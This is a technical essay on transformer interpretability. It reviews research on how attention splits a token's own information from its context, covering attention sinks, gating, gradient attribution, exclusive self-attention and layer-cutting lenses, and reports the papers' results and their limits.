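Golden found that most of the matrices act almost entirely along one direction. He measures this by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, which is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. The stable rank for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B across 100 short phrases. The leading output directions in Llama for "The bridge out of Marin is the" correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

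### Why a linear map for one prompt does not predict another

A matrix can reproduce the output to 13 decimal places without being a complete description of the model. For example, let $f(x)=x\cdot x$, and suppose we record $x=3$ and hold the first factor constant. The frozen map is then $3x$. At $x=3$ it gives 9, which is exact, but at $x=4$ it gives 12 instead of 16.

The ordinary derivative at 3 is 6. Adding 6 to 9 for the step from 3 to 4 gives 15, a fair prediction, but multiplying the derivative by the input gives $6\times3=18$, not 9. This is why, in Golden, the detached Jacobian reconstructs the output and the ordinary one doesn't. In a ReLU network without biases, the two Jacobians are the same. Golden calls the detached Jacobian "pointwise" linear because it reconstructs the output only at the recorded input.

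He argues that this matters less for language models, since real inputs are separate tokens and nobody needs the points between two embeddings. That is reasonable for describing one prompt, but it doesn't help with comparing prompts, since replacing "France" with "Italy" gives the model a different input, for which it computes new attention weights and gates.

Oh and Schuler's subtraction has the same limit. Removing the "France" component leaves unchanged the attention weights and MLP slopes that the model computed with "France" in the prompt, so the resulting probability is not what the model would have predicted without the word.

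In his steering trials, Golden computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices reproduced the old prompt's answer, so they were clearly not a general rule for processing new text.

### Gradients in BERT

Gradient attribution holds nothing fixed. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, differentiated each hidden vector in BERT-base with respect to every input embedding $x_k$. They divided the size of each derivative by the total over all input tokens:

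$$c_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{\|\partial h_i/\partial x_k\|}{\sum_m\|\partial h_i/\partial x_m\|}$$

These derivatives include the effects of changed queries, keys, normalisation scales and gates. Across 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens, the median share of the token at the same position fell steadily with depth:

| Layer of BERT-base | Median share of the token's own input | Tokens for which another input has a larger share |
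|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The last median is close to the 8% from the compounding rule, but the agreement looks like a coincidence because after one layer the rule gives 81%, while the gradient share is only 30.6%.

Part of the gap may come from how the two measures combine the other tokens' contributions. Suppose 57 other tokens each contribute a vector 4% as long as the token's own, all at right angles to one another. Adding their lengths gives $57\times0.04=2.28$, so the token's own share is $1/3.28$, or 30%. Adding the vectors first gives a total length of about 0.30, so the token's own share is 77%. The gradient measure adds sizes separately, so many small influences add up to a large total, and the token's own share tends to be lower in longer texts.

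A token can still be recognisable from its hidden vector even when its share is low. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn hidden vectors back into input embeddings, then looked for the nearest embedding in the same sentence. Even in the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. The test is easier than it sounds because there are only a few dozen candidates and each input embedding also includes its position, but random guessing would be right only about 2% of the time. The result may not apply to decoders, whose training does not reward keeping the current token.

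### Predicting a later vector from an earlier one

Researchers can also test whether information survives from one middle layer of a network to another. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted linear maps that predict the hidden vector at one layer of Gemma 2 2B from the vector at the same position some layers earlier. "Transport" in their title means movement across layers, whereas the transported part of an attention update comes from other positions.

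The researchers judged the maps by how well they predicted features from sparse autoencoders. If a map predicted a feature well, they considered the feature carried forward linearly. Otherwise, they concluded that later layers had computed it afresh. Maps into layer 10 from one or four layers earlier explained more than 95% of the variance in many features. The fit generally got worse over longer distances and in later layers. For layer 21, however, the fit was worst from ten layers earlier and improved at longer distances, which the researchers don't explain.

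They also replaced the real vectors with predicted ones at five positions in each sequence of 256 tokens. Over distances of fewer than five layers, this caused less than 1.2% of the damage caused by setting the vectors to zero, and over ten layers it caused 7.1%. Setting vectors to zero is very damaging, so the maps might look worse in a stricter comparison.

The researchers estimate how many directions take part in this linear transport from the squared correlations $\rho_i^2$ between matched directions in the two layers:

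$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i(\rho_i^2)^2}$$

For layer 10, the estimate is 2,198 of 2,304 dimensions from one layer earlier and 1,291 from ten layers earlier. But the formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, regardless of their strength, so it would return all 2,304 even if every squared correlation were only 0.1.

We can't tell where a feature came from by how well a linear map predicts it from an earlier vector at the same position. The earlier vector already contains context, so a well-predicted feature may have come from another token. If the prediction is poor, attention may have brought in something new, or the MLP may have applied a nonlinear function to what was already there. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that they tested only same-position maps in one model, and that a linear map can't distinguish a preserved feature from a new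 combination of old ones.

### Following queries and keys

Decomposing a forward pass shows what information attention moved from each token, but not how the tokens influenced the attention weights. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) try to include this influence with a method called UNPACK. It works backwards from the score of one predicted token after a single ordinary run of the model.

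The method first measures how much each attention head, MLP and embedding at the last position contributed to that score. It divides a head's credit among the source positions according to their attention weights and, in one version, how far their projected values point along the head's output. It then passes the credit to earlier components that contributed to the head's keys, queries and values. An MLP's credit goes to earlier components at the same position. The method repeats these steps until all the credit it still follows has reached the input embeddings.

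The test sentences resemble "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Alice". Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads responsible in GPT-2 small by intervening on them. Some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, others pass this information to the last position, and a third group copies a name to the output. The second group changes the *queries* of the copying heads, which steers their attention away from "Bob". With the attention weights fixed, the trace attributes the information copied from "Alice" to "Alice", but it omits the second "Bob"'s role in directing attention there.

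UNPACK recovered this connection in every run by tracing back through the queries of the copying heads. The middle group had a median rank of 1 among earlier heads. UNPACK recovered the other two known connections in at least 95% of runs.

Across 100 prompts, versions that followed only keys ranked "Alice" first in 1% to 21% of cases, while versions that followed keys, queries and values did so in 51% to 97%. In the Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the best version ranked the correct name first every time. A decomposed forward pass with fixed attention weights follows only values. The comparison has no values-only version, so these results don't measure how much such a pass loses by fixing the weights.

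UNPACK also assigns credit partly by convention, giving keys, queries and values one third each, a split that doesn't follow from the model's equations. Where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, it limits the credit to keep it from growing too large, so the total is only approximately conserved. All the tests use one kind of sentence, whose circuit was already known.

Several versions also assigned much of the attribution to the start-of-text marker, an attention sink. When the researchers excluded it from the ranking, one version's success rate rose from 51% to 98%. The version that accounted for the direction of the projected values hardly needed this correction. In the copying heads, the marker's projected value had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the head's output, compared with 0.93 for the correct name.

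## How attention sinks and attention to the current token distort the split

Both ways of splitting the update count an attention sink as a source like any other position, which can make context look far more influential than it was. The reason involves the sink's projected value and how the sink affects everything else the head adds.

### The length and direction of a sink's value

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* measured value vectors in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. In each model, the first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head. The paper rounds this to 3 to 10 times shorter, the figure quoted earlier, though a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter.

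The first token's value also points in an unusual direction. Its median cosine with another token's value was between −0.1 and −0.2. Between two ordinary values, the median was about 0.1 in the LLaMA and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found about −0.2 and 0.2, respectively, in Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary values therefore tend slightly toward a common direction, while the sink's value points slightly away from it.

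If a model always puts the same marker at the first position, that position's projected value in a given head is the same vector for every prompt, because later tokens cannot affect it. The sink then adds this constant vector, scaled by an attention weight, at "is". The actual-weight split counts this contribution as transported, although the vector contains no information about France or capitals.

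A short value vector with a very large attention weight can still make the largest single contribution. *Geometric Analysis* multiplied each source's attention weight by the length of its value vector and recorded which source had the largest product. In 50% to 61% of heads in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the sink had the largest product more often than any other source. This measure compares the sink only with individual sources, and many small contributions may add up to more than the sink's.

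### Doing nothing, or cancelling the rest

On the passive account, a sink exists because softmax weights must sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere, and a position with a near-zero value is a harmless place for it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this a no-op and prove a lemma about it. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight on the sink, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no projected value is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's projected value $p_s$ satisfies

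$$\|p_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The other sources together add a vector no longer than $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. Since the output is at most $\delta$ long, the sink's weighted value is at most $\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}$ long. Dividing by the sink's weight bounds the length of its value. If the sink gets 95% of the weight and the output is at most 2% as long as the longest value, the sink's value is at most 7.4% as long as the longest value. If the sink gets only half the weight, the bound is 104%, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 100%.

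Cunningham and Muça Cirone give a more active account. Because ordinary values lean in a common direction, many small attention weights can add up to a noticeable push that way, even when none of the sources matters. They argue that the sink's value cancels this push. Their approximation for the length of a head's output is

$$\|o_i\|\approx\sqrt{\alpha^2\|p_s\|^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma+(1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

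where $\alpha$ is the sink's weight, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other projected values, and $\gamma$ is their average dot product with the sink's. If heads simply went quiet as the sink took more weight, the output would be shortest at $\alpha=1$. In the head of Llama-3.1-8B that they plotted, it was shortest at a weight well below 1.

This alone doesn't establish that the sink opposes anything. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at

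$$\alpha_{\min}=\frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{\kappa^2+\|p_s\|^2-2\gamma}$$

which is below 1 whenever $\gamma<\|p_s\|^2$. A sink perpendicular to all other values ($\gamma=0$) would meet that condition too. Opposition moves the minimum further from 1 and makes it deeper, by an amount that depends on where the rest of the weight goes. The table works this out for ordinary values of length 1, with a cosine of 0.2 between any two of them and −0.2 between each of them and the sink's value.

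| Length of the sink's value | Rest of the weight | Sink weight at the minimum | Shortest output | Output at sink weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | On one token | 0.97 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | Spread over very many | 0.88 | 0.080 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | On one token | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | Spread over very many | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

When the weight is spread over many tokens, the parts of their values that point in different directions mostly cancel, which leaves the common direction that the sink opposes. So the active account works best for the weak, scattered attention that Cunningham and Muça Cirone had in mind, and for sinks at the longer end of the measured range.

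I think the two accounts are more similar than they sound. A sink value of exactly zero is ideal only for a head that puts all its weight on the sink. If 10% of the weight stays on ordinary tokens, the output is exactly zero when the sink's value is one ninth as long as their weighted average value and points the opposite way. So when a no-op head leaves some weight on ordinary tokens, a short sink value that points partly against theirs is roughly what would cancel their contribution.

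Direct tests of removing the first token's value have given different results. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank it towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse. But *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the first token's value to zero reduces performance only negligibly. Both results can be right if the worsening is small.

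Even a large loss wouldn't be conclusive evidence of opposition. The first position's own attention update consists entirely of its own projected value, so shrinking that value also changes the first position's vector in later layers, and possibly the key that attracts attention to it. Later layers may also have adapted to a constant vector, regardless of its direction. A better test of opposition would rotate the sink's value without changing its length.

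### A head that learns to switch itself off

Fesser and colleagues tested whether a head learns a null value when it needs one by training a single attention head, with no MLP, on sequences of 32 random vectors. A vector was flagged if it had a positive dot product with a fixed, randomly chosen direction. The head had to output zero for flagged vectors and reproduce the others, so it could not output zero for every vector. In all the runs they tested, the head learned a sink with a value close to zero, rather than a set of ordinary values that cancelled one another.

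In a second version, they gave the head a dedicated sink token at the first position and ignored errors there. At some positions the layer had to return its input unchanged, so the head had to add nothing. At the rest, the layer had to return zero, so the head had to cancel the residual vector. The trained head gave the sink 99.3% of its attention weight where it had to add nothing and 1.2% elsewhere. The sink's projected value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

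The researchers then changed either the sink's value or the attention it received:

| Change to the trained model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary value | 0.500 |
| Remove attention to the sink and renormalise | 0.144 |

The third row shows that a large attention weight on the sink can carry a large update. Normally it carries almost nothing because the sink's value is almost zero. The passive account is right for this model, but the task was a weak test of the active one because the inputs were random vectors, with no common direction for a fixed sink value to oppose. In language models, ordinary values do have a common direction.

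Some sinks do add something to the positions that attend to them. In another task, a two-layer model had to find one vector in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers learned to put more than 90% of their attention on the chosen position, whose value vector was as long as any other. The resulting attention pattern looked much like that of a no-op sink.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a pretrained image model. Sinks in the early and middle layers had values less than 0.2 times the normal length. In deeper layers, other sinks had values of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Replacing such a value with a sink value from a different image changed the result much less than replacing it with an ordinary value. The transported part can therefore be long yet carry almost nothing specific to the input. Image models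 let every position attend to every other, so sinks in decoders may behave differently. Fu and colleagues note that punctuation marks in language models can also become sinks, and that these sinks often contain information gathered from earlier words.

### The sink as a gate

Measuring the split by attention weight counts the sink as context. In the one-head example, other positions receive 95% of the weight, but 80 of those 95 points go to the sink. If we ignore the sink, the context word gets 75% of the remaining weight and the current position gets 25%.

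Counting by length avoids this error because the sink's projected value is short. Leaving the sink's contribution out of the transported part changes the context-mixing ratio in the example by less than one percentage point. But the sink has a second effect that lengths don't reveal. Fu and colleagues make it explicit by rewriting the head's output. With a sink value close to zero,

$$o_i\approx(1-a_{is})\sum_{j\ne s}\tilde a_{ij}\,p_j,\qquad \tilde a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{is}}$$

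The weights $\tilde a_{ij}$ sum to one over the real sources. The factor $1-a_{is}$ is a gate that scales everything they contribute.

In the example the gate is 0.2. If we drop the sink and renormalise, every remaining term becomes five times larger. The token's own contribution grows from $(0.05,0)$ to $(0.25,0)$ and the context word's from $(0,0.3)$ to $(0,1.5)$. Counting the residual vector $(2,0)$ as own-position material, the context share rises from 13% to

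$$\frac{1.5}{1.5+2.25}=40\%$$

Without the residual vector, the only term that bypasses the gate, the share stays at about 86%, because the gate scales the token's own contribution and the context word's equally.

The 13% still correctly describes what this layer did, but it doesn't mean that the head attends more to the current token, since the context word received three times as much weight. A low context-mixing ratio can mean that a layer's heads attend mainly to their own position, or that their gates are nearly closed.

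The gate also depends on both the token and its context. Fu and colleagues show that it equals

$$1-a_{is}=\sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\ne s}e^{s_{ij}}-s_{is}\Big)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The current query affects every score in this formula, and each key affects its own. The earlier edit that raised the context word's score by 2 also opened the gate from 0.20 to 0.59. A split with fixed attention weights uses the gate's recorded value and doesn't attribute it to either side.

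Training choices also affect the gates. In models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues penalized differences in average gate between heads in the same layer. The gates became more even, and average benchmark scores rose by 0.15 to 1.40 points. Two models with similar abilities could therefore have quite different context shares.

### What the full-self-attention reference restores

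With the full-self-attention reference, any weight on a sink counts as removing part of the token's own projected value. If a head gives 99% of its weight to a sink with a value of zero and 1% to the current position, it adds almost nothing, but its displacement is $-0.99\,p_i$. If a layer has many such heads, these apparent removals add up.

One could reduce the problem by keeping each sink weight as the model computed it and giving only the remaining weight to the current position. In the one-head example, the own-position part would be

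$$0.2\,(1,0)+0.8\,(-0.1,0)=(0.12,\ 0)$$

and the rest of the update would be $(-0.15,0.3)$. That is exactly the context word's contribution to the displacement, without the sink's much larger one, and its length is 0.34 instead of 1.07. However, the reference would then depend on the prompt through the sink weight. Ma and Wolfinger's regions and labels need a reference that stays the same for every prompt.

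Applying the reference in every layer causes another problem. In a model with rotary embeddings, running "is" alone from its embedding gives exactly what the model would compute if "is" came first in the text, which is where sinks usually form.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer of five such models. They used 100 texts of 64 tokens with no start marker. The table gives the percentage of heads in which a position received more than 30% of the attention, averaged over itself and all later positions.

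| Model | First position, unedited | Position 16, unedited | Position 16, self-attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

In four of the models, an ordinary token in the middle of a text became a strong sink. The effect was weak in Mistral-7B, but without a start marker that model's first position is rarely a sink either. Giving the first token's key a different rotary angle hardly weakened the sink, so the position number doesn't seem to be the cause.

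Kiya and colleagues think the cause is that the attention output contains a single, unmixed value. They tested this with texts that repeated one token, because averaging identical values gives the same result as taking one. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position developed the extremely large entries typical of a sink, even though attention was spread across positions. Inserting a different token ended the effect at later positions. The pattern was consistent in three models, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B it depended on the choice of tokens.

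Running a token alone from its embedding is therefore a poor way to estimate its context-free meaning, because the model may turn the token into a sink. The single-layer reference is less extreme, since it changes the self-weights in only that layer and starts from a vector that already contains context. Forcing self-attention only in the early layers reproduced most of the effect, which suggests that those layers matter most.

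### How much a position attends to itself

Kobayashi and colleagues report that, on average, 97.1% of the attention weight in BERT-base goes to other positions, leaving 2.9% for the current position. That is still well above the 0.8% that uniform attention would give the current position in a text of 122 tokens.

Averages can hide large differences between heads. When *Geometric Analysis* recorded the largest contributor at each position, the current token ranked first more often than any other contributor in only 5.8% to 17.2% of heads, depending on the model and text. Attention to the current token seems to dominate in a minority of heads and matter much less in the rest.

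Counting the self-weight term $a_{ii}p_i$ as own-position material makes sense because $p_i$ comes from the position's own vector. If the residual vector also counts, including this term barely changes the total length. In the one-head example, the term has length 0.05 and the residual vector has length 2. If the residual vector doesn't count, this term is the entire own-position part.

A token's attention to itself can be essential even when it adds only a short vector to the attention output. In *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, He, Zhang and Yan (2026) set every token's attention weight on itself to zero and renormalised the other weights. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from roughly 62% to 39.2% in Qwen3-1.7B and from roughly 73% to 40.7% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, both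 models did about as well as random guessing.

Some of the loss may come from the edit itself rather than from missing information about the current token. Renormalising enlarges every other contribution. The first position can attend only to itself, so removing its self-weight could destroy the sink and damage every later position. A less drastic edit would remove the self-weight term everywhere except at the first position and leave the other weights unchanged.

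### Material that duplicates the token's own

He and colleagues separate out the part of the transported material that merely repeats the current token's own value. If $\bar o_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the values, before the output matrix, they write

$$\bar o_i=a_{ii}v_i+c_{\parallel}+c_{\perp}$$

Here $c_{\parallel}$ and $c_{\perp}$ are the parts of the other positions' contribution parallel and perpendicular to $v_i$. In the earlier near-duplicate example, the token's own value was $(1,0)$ with weight 0.05, and the other value was $(0.9,0.3)$ with weight 0.95. Without the output matrix, the three terms are $(0.05,0)$, $(0.855,0)$ and $(0,0.285)$. The actual-weight split counts the last two as transported, although $(0.855,0)$ only lengthens the token's own value.

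He and colleagues removed different terms from trained models without retraining them:

| Removed from every layer | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 73.4% |
| The duplicate, $c_{\parallel}$ | 60.1% | 73.3% |
| The duplicate and the self-weight term | 53.4% | 63.4% |

Removing the duplicate barely hurt performance on these tasks, even though in Qwen3-0.6B it changed the attention output by 49% of the output's length. Removing the self-weight term as well hurt performance much more. A context share based on length would therefore include a large component that contributes little to performance on short tasks in these models.

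The duplicate matters more on longer texts. He and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that require finding and using information in long texts. Removing the duplicate lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 75.6% at about 4,000 tokens and from 79.3% to 62.0% at about 12,000. Although $c_{\parallel}$ always lies along the token's own value, its length depends on the other tokens and how much attention they receive. That length may be useful information about the context, so it is hard to classify the duplicate as either own-position or transported material.

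Zhai's exclusive self-attention removes the whole direction during training. Each head computes its usual average and then subtracts everything along the current token's value:

$$z_i=\bar o_i-\frac{\bar o_i\cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}\,v_i$$

This removes both the self-weight term and the duplicate. Zhai reasons that the residual connection already carries the position's own information to the MLP, so attention can specialise in context.

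Zhai trained models with about 0.7, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The modified models had lower training and validation loss at all three sizes. Their average scores on eight benchmarks were higher by 0.26, 1.03 and 1.36 points, though some individual scores fell. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss advantage grew as the training sequences lengthened from 512 to 16,384 tokens. He and colleagues also trained models without this direction and found gains of 0.7 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.5 points at 2.7 billion. So models can learn to work without the direction if they never had it, even though a model trained with it relies on it.

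Exclusive self-attention also makes the two definitions of the own-position part agree. A position that attends only to itself has $\bar o_i=v_i$, so the head adds nothing. Excluding the residual vector, both the actual-weight split and the full-self-attention reference then give an own-position part of zero. Weight on the current position only reduces what the other positions add, which is why Zhai calls the method an implicit attention sink.

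Removing the component of the attention output along a token's own value leaves a vector that still depends on that token. If attention brings in $(0.9,0.3)$, a token whose value is $(1,0)$ is left with $(0,0.3)$, while one whose value is $(0,1)$ is left with $(0.9,0)$.

### Learned sinks and output gates

Some recent models give heads another way to switch off. GPT-OSS adds a learned number $b$ to the softmax as if it were the score of an extra source:

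$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}+e^{b}}$$

This extra source takes a weight $a_{\varnothing}$ but has no value vector. The weights on the real tokens therefore sum to $1-a_{\varnothing}$.

The actual-weight split is still exact because the own-position and transported parts add up to the update. The missing weight $a_{\varnothing}$ belongs to neither part, so a count by weight has to leave it out. The share of context is then the weight on other tokens divided by $1-a_{\varnothing}$. Each head now also scales its value bias by $1-a_{\varnothing}$ instead of adding it exactly once.

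The full-self-attention reference changes more. The weight a head withholds from the current position no longer equals the weight on other positions, so the displacement has an extra term:

$$D_i=\sum_{\text{heads}}\Big[\sum_{j<i}a_{ij}(p_j-p_i)\;-\;a_{\varnothing}\,p_i\Big]$$

If a learned sink replaces the first-token sink in the one-head example at the same weight of 0.80, the update is $(0.05,0.3)$ and the displacement is $(-0.95,0.3)$. The learned sink, which isn't part of the prompt, contributes $-0.80$ of the $-0.95$.

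A token that stands alone in such a model doesn't have a self-weight of 1 either. Its self-weight is $\sigma(s_{ii}-b)$, which depends on its own query and key, so the reference no longer matches what the model does with a single token. A single-token network can still be defined with the correct self-weight, but its attention step is no longer a fixed matrix, so Ma and Wolfinger's piecewise-linear theorem would fail for it even with ReLU units and no normalisation. The labels still work, because they require only a fixed function from a vector to the scores.

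Qwen3-Next uses an explicit gate: each head computes a number between 0 and 1 from the current position's vector alone and multiplies its output by that number. If the gate is held at its recorded value, the own-position and transported parts shrink by the same factor. The gating effect of a first-token sink, by contrast, also depends on the other tokens' keys. A token processed by itself still passes through Qwen3-Next's gate, so its attention step is again nonlinear.

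Neither design guarantees that ordinary sinks disappear. Fu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink but can still give its first token substantial attention, so the gate should include the weight on both the learned sink and the first token. They suggest looking for sources with a high attention weight and a short value vector.

Even that test would miss sinks whose value vectors are long. When Fesser and colleagues added output gates to an image model, the number of no-op sinks per image fell from 0.25 to zero, but the number of sinks per image that add a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

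## What happens when a position is cut off from its context

Most of the measurements so far describe ordinary forward passes. They show how much attention adds to a vector, but not whether the prediction depends on that addition. To test this, researchers stop a position from receiving any more information from the rest of the prompt and check whether the prediction stays the same.

### The Geometric Lens

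Ma and Wolfinger use this kind of cut to find the region label of a hidden vector. Their Geometric Lens works in four steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden vector at one position as it enters some layer.
2. In that layer and every later one, set the position's self-weight to 1 in every head and its other attention weights to 0.
3. Run the remaining layers on the saved vector.
4. Read off the token with the highest score.

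Two older tools also turn a hidden vector into a token. Logit Lens skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding layer directly to the vector. Patchscopes inserts the vector into an unrelated prompt, such as "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", and reads the continuation. The Geometric Lens processes the vector further, unlike Logit Lens, but gives it no new context.

Ma and Wolfinger compared Patchscopes, Logit Lens and the Geometric Lens on 249 prompts of the form "The capital of [country] is", using Phi-2, a model with 32 layers. Patchscopes' output settled on the final answer by about layer 18. The other two methods reached it only in the last several layers. Logit Lens kept fluctuating between layers 25 and 32, whereas the Geometric Lens stayed on the right token once it got there.

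For France, the Geometric Lens reached "Paris" at about layer 24 or 25. From that layer on, the vector at "is" contained enough for the rest of the network to produce the answer without attending to any other position. A wrong reading, such as some other token at layer 10, is harder to interpret because the vector may lack context it would have received later, or the forced self-weights may have disrupted the later layers.

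Between layers 20 and 25, the lens ranked "Paris" without a leading space highest, then switched to the version with a space, which fits the sentence. Ma and Wolfinger infer that the model retrieves the fact first and determines the grammatical form later. This detailed comparison comes from a single prompt, so I would treat it as only suggestive.

### Cities that have swapped names

Their main test uses prompts that begin with a distraction. One prompt states that Marseille and Lyon have traded names in an invented world, then ends with "The Louvre Museum is located in the city of" for the model to complete. The right answer is still Paris, but the models answered with one of the two distracting cities more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.5 wrote 100 factual prompts for each of three target cities. Ma and Wolfinger added the distractions and took each lens's reading at layer 20 as its answer.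 The table gives the share of correct answers for Paris, London and Berlin, in that order.

| Model | Normal output | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.56 / 0.31 / 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 / 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.52 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.61 / 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.01 / 0.24 | 0.41 / 0.03 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.06 / 0.50 |
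| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.19 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.28 / 0.36 |

The Geometric Lens does best or ties for best in every case. With 100 prompts per city, its lead over Patchscopes for Paris on Phi-2 is a single prompt, but the gap for Berlin is far too large to be due to chance. Part of the improvement over normal output comes from reading an earlier layer, since Logit Lens also beats the normal output in most cases.

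A natural interpretation is that by layer 20 the vector at the last position already favours Paris, and later attention brings in Lyon or Marseille and overrides it. But all three target cities are capitals and better known than the competing cities, so the lens would also score well if forced self-attention only pushed the model towards common city names. Prompts where the right answer is the less famous city would test this.

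The choice of layer also matters. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 because their earlier trajectories had shown factually correct tokens between layers 20 and 25. Those trajectories came from other prompts, so Ma and Wolfinger did not tune the layer on the test itself. But they used layer 20 in every model, although it is late in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and about halfway through the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B.

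The lens separates context that arrived before a given layer from context that arrived after it, so even a correct reading doesn't separate the token from its context. Because the last word before the answer, "of", contains no information about the Louvre, attention must have brought that information in before layer 20.

The forced weights are also unusual for the model. In the one-head example, the real vector after attention is $(1.97,0.3)$. The lens would produce $(3,0)$, because it restores own-position material that the head had suppressed. Skipping attention would leave $(2,0)$, which is much closer to the real vector. The risk of turning the position into an attention sink is probably smaller at layer 20 than at layer 2, since Kiya and colleagues found that the early layers produce most of that effect.

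Ma and Wolfinger leave causal intervention on the model's behaviour to later work. One useful experiment would be to block attention to "Marseille" and "Lyon" from layer 20 onwards in an otherwise normal run. If the model then answered "Paris", that would be much stronger evidence that late attention causes the error.

### Changing the context from some layer upward

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, had already tested how long a model needs its earlier positions. They left the current position alone and changed what it could receive from the others, starting at a chosen layer. They tried three changes in Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which all have 32 layers:

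- *Freezing* keeps the earlier positions' vectors as they were at the chosen layer, so later layers attend to old versions of them.
- *Noise* replaces those vectors with random or shuffled ones of the same length.
- *Skipping* removes attention from every layer after the chosen one and keeps the MLPs.

They tested the models on 194 questions about capitals, on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, and on summaries of news articles. They used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, for sums of single digits. The table shows roughly how many layers have to run normally before each change does little harm.

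| Change | Capitals | Single-digit sums | SQuAD, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 15 | 16 | 18–20 |
| Noise | 20–25 | All but the last tenth | 25–27 |
| Skipping attention | 20–25 | Never harmless | 27 |

Freezing the other positions doesn't cut a position off from its context, because attention still brings in information from their old vectors. Freezing shows that the other positions need little further processing after about halfway through the layers. This fits the result of Csordás and colleagues, who skipped late layers at earlier positions in Llama 3.1 70B and found almost no effect on later positions.

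Replacing the other positions with noise is closer to actually cutting off the context, but it is more disruptive. Attention still adds values from those positions, and the values are now random. The noise also replaces the first position, which probably destroys the attention sink and shifts more weight to random vectors. A model could therefore fail this test even if it no longer needed anything from its context.

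In a fourth experiment, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the vector at "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the vector at "France" from another prompt. Doing this in roughly the first two thirds of the network changed the answer to "Paris", but doing it in the last third left the answer as "Rome". By then, information about Italy had left the position of "Italy", though it might still have been at another earlier position, such as the question mark. The noise experiment largely rules that out for capitals, because the noise overwrites all the earlier positions and becomes harmless at a similar depth.

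They conclude that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. This description fits the capitals task well, since the model needs only one fact about one word. It fits tasks with longer texts less well. On SQuAD, Mistral needed 30 of its 32 layers even with freezing, and neither Mistral nor Yi fully recovered with noise. In the summaries, noise clearly hurt Llama 2 and Mistral at every depth. A model that has to copy a phrase or summarise an article probably needs to look back at the text for each new word.

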